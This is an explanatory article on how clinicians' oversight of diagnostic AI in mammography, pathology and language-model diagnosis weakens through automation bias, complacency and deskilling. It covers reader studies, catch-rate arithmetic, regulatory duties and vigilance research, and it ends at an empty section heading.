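# How clinician oversight of diagnostic AI degrades and what sustains it

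## What does overseeing diagnostic AI involve, and how can it fail?

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical data, most often images, and returns a finding such as a mark on a suspicious spot, a risk score or a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists, pathologists and endoscopists use it. In most of these uses a clinician still makes the decision, and hospitals and regulators count on that clinician to notice when the software is wrong, a task usually called human oversight.

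Suppose a woman attends routine breast screening with a small cancer partly hidden by dense tissue, and the software marks nothing on her mammogram. A radiologist with a long list of other examinations waiting opens the images and sees no marks. If the radiologist finds the cancer anyway, oversight has worked. She may instead miss a cancer she would have found on her own, because no mark drew her eye to it. Or she may miss one she would have missed with or without the software, in which case she checked sincerely but added nothing. Both kinds of miss appear in the records as a normal report and a cancer that is found later.

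### Reading arrangements

How much depends on the radiologist varies with the point at which she sees the AI's output, and with who else looks.

In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the AI's output while first examining the images. A radiologist opens the examination with the software's marks or scores already on the screen, looks at the images and writes the report. In endoscopy, computer-aided detection software (CADe) draws boxes around suspected polyps on the live video as the endoscopist moves the camera through the bowel. Concurrent reading is quick and fits existing habits. The drawback for oversight is that the clinician never forms a view independently of the AI, so nobody knows afterwards what she would have concluded alone.

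"AI as second reader" has more than one meaning. In the older sense, the clinician reads the images unaided, then turns on the software's marks and rechecks the marked areas. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram, the phrase usually means that the software is part of that double reading. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes two such designs, both from Ng and colleagues. With AI as a "supporting reader", one radiologist reads the mammogram, and the software's result counts as the second reading if the two agree. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the case. A simulation on more than 280,000 past examinations suggested that this could cut second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. With AI as an "additional reader", both radiologists still read the mammogram.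 The case goes to an arbitrator only if both have cleared the woman and the software flags her. In routine practice, this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls.

The two designs rely on radiologists to very different degrees. Under the supporting-reader design, nobody looks again for a cancer that the software and the first radiologist both miss, so detection depends heavily on that one radiologist. An additional reader can add a finding but does not replace any radiologist's reading. If it misses a cancer, the chance of detection is therefore the same as with ordinary double reading, unless the radiologists are less careful because they know the software is also checking.

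Triage software acts earlier, on the queue, and in its mildest form only changes the order in which clinicians read images. A US device rule, which FindLaw reproduces, defines this type as software that notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, does not point to any spot on the image, and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". In one hospital deployment that the 2026 review describes, reordering cut the average time to report a scan showing a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A patient whose clot the software misses may wait longer than before, but someone still reads the scan eventually.

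In a stronger form of triage, the AI score decides how many radiologists read each examination. A screening programme can send high-scoring mammograms to two radiologists and low-scoring ones to one or none. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the breast-screening software Vara gained European certification in September 2026 to report normal examinations in 32 countries with no direct radiologist review. Oversight of those examinations consists only of setting the threshold and auditing results afterwards, so no clinician can catch an error when the examination is reported.

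A language model used for diagnosis receives the history, symptoms and test results and returns a ranked list of diagnoses or a written assessment, which the clinician accepts, revises or rejects. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes this as a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Radiology is moving the same way. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that its software for drafting chest X-ray reports had received the US regulator's Breakthrough Device Designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds review but is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai announced that it had received the designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

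Text from a language model is harder to check than a mark on an image, because a physician who doubts it has to go back to the patient or the record, while a radiologist can simply look at the marked spot. The text also gives no sign that the model has left out a diagnosis. Language models tend to put false statements in a confident and convincing tone, which, as AHRQ points out, makes them hard to detect without careful review. Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, clinicians may be less inclined to think of rarer ones.

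### Measuring the check

Sensitivity and specificity are two standard measures of diagnostic accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are flagged as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who are cleared. Both can be measured for the software alone, the clinician alone, or the two together.

Average accuracy figures are too coarse for evaluating oversight. In a study cited in the 2026 review, 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations with and without AI. With AI, their average sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their average specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These averages don't show how the readers did on the scans where the AI was wrong, which are the ones for which a hospital wants a human check.

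A clinician who accepts a wrong output makes one of two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as recalling a healthy woman because the AI flagged her scan. An error of omission is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it, as may have happened with the mammogram above. The catch rate is the share of cases where the AI is wrong in which the clinician still reaches the right answer. The false override rate is the share of cases where the AI is right in which she rejects its answer.

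Neither figure means much without the other. On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who always contradicted the software would catch every error but also reject every correct answer, while one who always agreed would never override wrongly but never catch an error. The standard for a catch is higher when a language model lists diagnoses, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not count.

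### Why the misses do not multiply

It is not safe to assume that an AI and a radiologist miss cancers independently of each other, that the radiologist reads exactly as she does alone, or that the pair acts whenever either of them sees something. If all three were true, an AI that misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist who misses 20% would together miss 10% of 20%, or 2%.

The correct sum starts from what the AI did. Among patients who have the disease, let *m* be the AI's miss rate, *c* the clinician's catch rate on the patients the AI missed, and *f* her false override rate on the patients the AI found. Then:

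team miss rate = *m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *f*

This formula depends on how well the radiologist, with the AI's output in front of her, detects cancers the AI has already missed, not on her overall miss rate of 20%.

An invented example shows how much this can change the result. The AI misses 10 of 100 cancers. These are probably harder than average to detect, because a faint or half-hidden tumour is difficult for both software and people, so suppose the radiologist reading alone would miss 5 of them, rather than the 2 her overall miss rate would suggest. When she reads with the software, it marks nothing on these ten mammograms, so she searches them a little less thoroughly and misses 7. If she also dismisses 2 of the 90 correct marks as false alarms, the pair misses 9 of the 100 cancers, more than four times the 2 expected from multiplying their miss rates.

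Missing nine cancers is still far better than the 20 she would miss alone. A hospital that compared radiologists with and without the software would correctly report a large success. But her review of the AI's results prevented only one miss overall. The software alone would have missed 10 cancers, and she caught 3 of those but wrongly dismissed 2 that it had found. In general, her review reduces misses only if *m* × *c* is larger than (1 − *m*) × *f*. The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with healthy patients in place of sick ones.

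In this example, the difficulty of the cases and the influence of the AI's output both lowered the catch rate. According to the 2026 review, human and AI errors only partly overlap; human errors often come from fatigue or distraction, and AI errors often come from unfamiliar cases or missing context. This leaves room for catching errors, but the two kinds of error may still be correlated, and clinicians may make different errors once they see the AI's answer. To isolate the output's influence, researchers have to give clinicians the same AI-missed cases with and without the output.

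### Four ways oversight can weaken

A radiologist who sees a wrong AI score can shift her judgement towards it within seconds. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration says in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software that the bias increases in urgent situations, when users have no time to consider other information. A reader study, in which several clinicians judge the same cases with known answers, can measure this deference in a day or two if the AI is wrong on some of the cases and the clinicians also read cases without the AI.

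Over weeks of use, clinicians may monitor an AI system less closely because it has been reliable so far, a problem known as automation complacency. AHRQ is concerned that clinicians who rarely encounter errors will become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. Ordinary reader studies are poorly suited to measuring this effect because, if the AI errs on a third of the test cases, participants soon learn to be careful. Researchers need to follow the same clinicians through a long run of work in which errors are about as rare as in practice, which requires a great many cases to observe enough errors.

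Deskilling, the loss of unaided performance in someone who once had the skill, would take months or years. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how this might happen to pathologists who examine bone marrow smears for a blood cancer. As software takes over the routine cells, pathologists see less of the full range of appearances and may lose the skill to recognise a wrong classification. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements. To test it, researchers must take the AI away and compare clinicians' unaided performance with their performance before they had it, preferably alongside colleagues who never used it, since caseloads and equipment change over the same period.

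Trainees face a different problem, called never-skilling, in which they may not acquire a skill at all because AI did the task while they were learning. The 2026 review gives the example of triage software that moves an emergency scan to the top of the list with an alert attached, so the trainee already knows the answer when first looking at the scan. Because trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare with, the evidence has to come from groups who trained with and without AI and then took the same test unaided.

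Any of these would show up in a hospital's figures as a low or falling catch rate, so the catch rate alone cannot identify the cause. Testing the radiologist with the AI switched off narrows it down. If she still finds the cancers, the problem is deference or attention, and changing how she works with the software might fix it. If she misses them, the problem is a lack of skill, which a new screen layout will not fix.

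### Who requires a human check

Official bodies largely assume that a clinician will review the output. They differ in how far they oblige anyone to make that review possible.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can only make recommendations. According to Becaris Publishing, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers models that handle text, images and other data together, contains over 40 recommendations and describes automation bias as a risk for professionals and patients. Under WHO's wider principles, as summarised in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, health professionals should retain meaningful oversight of AI-supported decisions.

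US law imposes no general duty of human review for diagnostic AI. However, one condition for exempting decision-support software from device regulation is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA's non-binding guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption because clinicians would be unlikely to have time for such a review. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption and is regulated as a device. The rules for each type of device define the human's role. For example, under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, diagnostic decisions "are made by the clinical user", and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the device improves readers' performance. The measures that the rule lists as suitable, including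 sensitivity and specificity, are averages over a set of cases, so a product could pass even if clinicians caught few of the AI's errors.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

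These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as employment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to most diagnostic AI. The simplest devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not in the high-risk category, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The duties may also change before they take effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing points to a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

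Article 14 will not require a person to look at every scan, even once it is in force, or set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. It requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but has no equivalent rule for medicine. Its only requirement on automation bias is that providers enable overseers to be aware of the tendency. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this requirement challenging to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias.

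## How often do clinicians accept AI advice that is wrong?

The rates at which clinicians catch wrong AI advice vary widely between studies, and not all studies isolate the AI's influence. Some experiments isolate it by having the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI, but several well-known ones instead compare cases where the advice was wrong with cases where it was right.

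### Mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice from a sham AI. The radiologists believed the advice came from a newly developed product, according to Sánchez's 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?* They graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

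Radiologists at every experience level were much less accurate when the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

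The radiologists read every mammogram with AI advice, so the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced group would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, not 60. A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision about the patient, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

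In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, commercial software that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had picked cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

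On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers) to 39% with it (5 or 6 cancers). The additional misses are errors of omission. Case difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the same readers assessed the same cancers both times.

The readers did better with AI on the 14 false alarms. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the median reader correctly cleared 3 of these women alone and 5 or 6 with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone. Only two did so with the software, although it displayed three marks.

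Automation bias does not explain that improvement, since the readers moved away from the AI's answer. If the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, they would both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the software displayed. All ten read without AI first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second look. If, in the second round, the readers were as likely as before to find the 26 cancers the software had marked correctly, the missing marks are the likelier cause of the fall in sensitivity. If they found fewer of those cancers too, a general reluctance to recall is at least part of the cause.

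Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. However, a more sensitive setting would slow every session, since median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

### What the eye movements show

The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 11 instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI output did not alter fixation behaviour.

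The researchers interpret the lower rate as reduced search effort. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane goes further and writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", which was that readers searched less when the output on the screen was reassuring. That is more than the data support. One fewer pause per mammogram is a weak explanation for missing four or five more cancers out of 14. A rate measured over a whole examination also cannot show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked at it and judged it harmless. Those two failures call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires knowing whether each reader looked at the tumour, and for how long.

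Readers' gaze changed only where the software was wrong. This counts against the possibility that they searched faster because they partly remembered the mammograms from six weeks earlier, which might have sped up their search of all the images. But the study included only six healthy women whom the software correctly left unmarked, so it had little chance of detecting a change in that group.

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is compatible with the Nottingham team's result, because a search that concentrates on certain areas is efficient when the cancer is inside them but may miss cancer elsewhere.

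### Pathology

Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test on a sample with too few of them can come back falsely negative. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

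In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But the 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among those where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

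The AI nevertheless brought the experts closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Anchoring helps to explain how a better average can coexist with 38 spoiled judgements. A number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, and in this experiment the final estimate was roughly

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

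plus a constant. Take an expert who first put a sample at 20%, correctly, and then saw the AI put it at 40%. Leaving the constant aside, she would end up near 29%. She has rejected much of the AI's advice and is still on the wrong side of the line.

Some movement towards the AI's estimate is sensible, since a competent and independent adviser deserves about half the weight. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though by less. They judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown, and the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 on those images. The number of spoiled judgements was the same with and without the countdown, 19 out of 280 in each condition, but under time pressure those wrong estimates were further from the truth (27.8 percentage points on average, against 19.4). More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Pathologists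 are known to disagree widely on this task, and nobody repeated the estimates without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 38 spoiled judgements.

A much larger trial in lung pathology had a more reassuring headline result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the PulmoFoundation model with eight pathologists. Each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, in random order and four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 matched pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Pathologists who were right without the AI adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

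But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so there were few opportunities for harm. The 12 are 10% of those 120. The final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 (77.5%) and was correct in 26 (21.7%).

Like the 0.2%, the 77.5% is easy to misread. In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so most of that figure reflects hard cases. The fairest denominator counts only observations where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone. There were at most 39 of these: 12 in which the pathologist matched the AI's wrong answer, 26 in which the pathologist ended up correct, and the one remaining observation. The pathologists therefore abandoned a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of such observations (12 of 39).

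The same figures show that the pathologists and the AI tended to make errors on the same cases. Without AI, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all observations, but in at least 81 of the 120 (68%) where the AI was wrong. This evidence comes from few cases, though. Eight pathologists read each case, so the 120 observations cover only about 15 cases.

The pathologists also erred by rejecting correct AI advice. The trial's totals imply that their final diagnosis was wrong in roughly 350 of the 5,144 observations where the AI was right, a false override rate of about 7%. By comparison, they avoided 26 AI errors.

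When a clinician and the AI make the same mistake, seeing the AI's answer can also keep the clinician from reconsidering. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this with the same tumour-cell task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. The experts followed the AI more closely when its output resembled their own mistaken first estimate, and agreement generally made them more confident. Counts of correct judgements overturned by AI advice miss this effect, because the experts were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer.

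### Language models

Wrong advice from a language model usually consists of a diagnosis and an argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

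Physicians offered the unaltered advice chose the correct leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those offered the flawed advice. Blinded physicians scored their diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of the flawed advice, because three of the recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed-advice group's accuracy on the other three would have been about 62%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been even larger. The trial had no group working without AI and no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

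In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, the physicians saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

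Physicians gave up their own answer in 17 (35%) of the 48 decisions in which they had been right and the model wrong, not far from the lower bound of 31% in lung pathology. They kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small and the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously.

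Drafting is a different task, because the clinician has to notice that something is wrong in a text that reads well. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

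- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. Only one physician addressed all four errors. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, whose researchers took part in the study, put the share who miss an error at 75%. That matches the result for the case of the child with ketoacidosis, which only five physicians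 flagged, but is higher than the average across the four drafts.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. That comparison hardly matters for the misspelt medicine, because the draft introduced the error.

### Why the rates differ

The table sets out the experiments that allow a catch rate to be calculated.

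| Clinicians and task | Cases with wrong AI output | Correct despite the wrong output | Correct on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists choosing a BI-RADS category (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40 | 19.8% to 45.5%, by experience | Not measured |
| Screening readers, cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | 14 of 60 | 39% | 71% |
| Screening readers, false alarms (Taib and colleagues) | 14 of 60 | 39% | 21% |
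| Pathologists diagnosing lung samples (Guo and colleagues) | 120 of 5,264 | 21.7% | At most 32.5% |
| Primary care physicians checking drafts (PcMED Project) | 4 of 18 | About 33% | Not measured |

Pathologists working alone would have got at most a third of the lung cases right, so their 21.7% catch rate, the lowest with a real diagnostic product, is not a sign that they were unusually deferential. Using the software lowered their catch rate by at most 11 percentage points. The screening readers caught a larger share of the cancers the software missed, but using it lowered their rate by 32 points. A hospital that saw only the third column would wrongly conclude that the pathologists were the more deferential group.

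In studies of wrong AI advice, the difficulty of the cases depends partly on whether the AI is real. Real software tends to fail on images that people also find hard, whereas researchers using a sham system can attach a wrong answer to any case, including one that most clinicians would get right. Sham systems are therefore good for detecting deference but poor for predicting how often a hospital's own system will mislead clinicians.

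All of these mammography experiments also contained far more errors than a screening service would see. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, found a pooled proportion of missed cancers of 0.12% at the highest threshold for flagging a mammogram. In the British experiment, the proportion was 14 in 60, or 23%, which is high enough to make readers wary.

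Experience protected clinicians in some experiments and not in others, possibly because the AI made different types of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. The NHS readers, who were also experienced, resisted false alarms too but did badly when the software left a cancer unmarked. Experts may find it easier to reject a false mark, which they can examine, than to notice that a mark is missing. The sham-AI experiment fits this explanation less well, because even very experienced radiologists often accepted a wrong category displayed on the screen.

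It also matters whether clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's output. Chanda's physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, whereas the NHS readers saw the marks while they were still searching. A clinician who has already formed a view at least knows when the AI contradicts it.

Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. So a low rate of catching AI errors does not by itself show that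 clinicians would have checked a human second opinion more closely.

### What the rates would mean in screening

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, with software that misses 10% of cancers. That leaves six for the radiologists to catch. They would miss about 1.7 of the six if they caught 71%, as the NHS readers did alone, and about 3.7 if they caught 39%, as the NHS readers did with the software running. That is about two more missed cancers per 10,000 women.

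Those two have to be weighed against the cancers that the software helps radiologists find. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard double reading detected 5.0. That is a net gain of 14 per 10,000, after subtracting any cancers that radiologists missed by deferring to the software. They could have missed two per 10,000 this way, but the net gain doesn't show whether they did.

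Rates in a real screening programme may be higher or lower than these laboratory rates. The 71% and 39% are medians from ten readers and 14 cancers chosen for an experiment, and the cancers that software misses in routine screening may be easier or harder to see. Readers may also be less careful in a test than at work because they know that missing something will not harm a patient. Under double reading, the second radiologist may find a cancer that the first missed.

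Familiarity with AI could raise or lower these rates. The NHS readers had little previous exposure to it, according to Hall. After months of use, they might learn which cancers the software tends to miss and search for them. They might also come to trust it more, because six missed cancers among 10,000 women, spread over several radiologists and discovered months or years later, would give each radiologist very little reason to doubt it.

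## Does attention fall when the AI is rarely wrong, and does catching errors restore it?

In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, software that misses 10% of cancers leaves one unmarked in about every 1,667 examinations. Readers in the English programme must each examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024), so a reader at that minimum would see about three of these cancers a year. If she caught 39% of them, as the median NHS reader did in the eye-tracking experiment, she would catch about one. She would learn of the other two only if they were found later and someone told her.

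Research on human performance gives three reasons to expect that a reader who rarely sees the software fail will search less carefully, though the evidence from radiology supports some of them more than others.

### Time on task

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. The longer people monitor something without a break, the worse they get at detecting rare signals, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

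Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined whether performance declines as experts read long lists of mostly normal mammograms. They used records from an English trial that began in 2012, in which 360 experts examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive women, about two hours of reading at the median pace. The experts also got faster, from a mean of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th, and recalled fewer women, from 4.66% down to 3.24%. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell over the session for both, so differences between the women at the start and end of a batch cannot explain the drop.

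In an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detection did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women (about 5%), while false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000. Both results are consistent with readers becoming less willing to recall women as the session goes on, but no less able to tell cancer from normal tissue. A lower detection rate alone could reflect either change, a weakness that *Beyond detection rate* identifies in much of the vigilance literature.

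Reading mammograms differs from watching Mackworth's clock in ways that probably matter. The image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas a double jump of the clock hand was gone in a moment. The reader also decides when to take a break. Endoscopy is more like the clock task because a polyp can slide out of view while the endoscopist is looking elsewhere. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their result to apply mainly to radiology and pathology that clinicians read at their own pace. For that kind of work, long sessions are a poor explanation for missed AI errors.

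### Steady automation

Complacency has a different cause. People monitor a system less closely because of how it has behaved so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

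After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had steady reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The experiment compared steady with changing reliability. It suggests that a system that behaves the same way every day is a risk, as most hospital software does between updates, but it does not show that a more accurate system always receives less attention. The effect also depended on participants having other tasks competing for their attention. A radiologist looking for cancer on one mammogram is arguably doing a single task, and the software's marks are part of it. A primary care physician who approves AI-drafted replies between appointments is in a situation more like the simulator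 participants'.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. But the 1993 experiment lasted two hours, so applying its result to a radiologist over two years is a long extrapolation.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers have replicated this low-prevalence effect many times.

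In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

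The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and in the clinic only one radiologist read each inserted case, so the 30% miss rate comes from 50 single readings. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. That is reasonable, though radiologists who know they are being tested may also search harder. Fifteen misses are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the result agrees with the laboratory work.

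AI makes this problem worse in one part of the workload and better in another. If, for illustration, the software in the programme above also flagged 5% of healthy women, it would flag about 55 of every 1,000 women, and 5.4 of those would have cancer, or roughly one in ten. The other 945 would include 0.6 cancers, or one in about 1,575, making cancer almost ten times rarer among them than the one in 167 the reader faced before the software arrived. If the low-prevalence effect holds at these rates, she should do better on the flagged examinations and worse on the others. The NHS readers' results on cancers the software did not mark are consistent with this, although most women in the set they read had cancer, so they are unlikely to have thought it rare.

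Searching the long list less thoroughly may be rational. As Evans and colleagues point out, reluctance to report something that almost never happens is usually wise. If a blank result from good software means cancer is ten times less likely, a reader who spends her time elsewhere may find more cancers in total. But a hospital may be counting on her to search as thoroughly as she would without the blank result.

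### Reliable and corrupted AI on newborn X-rays

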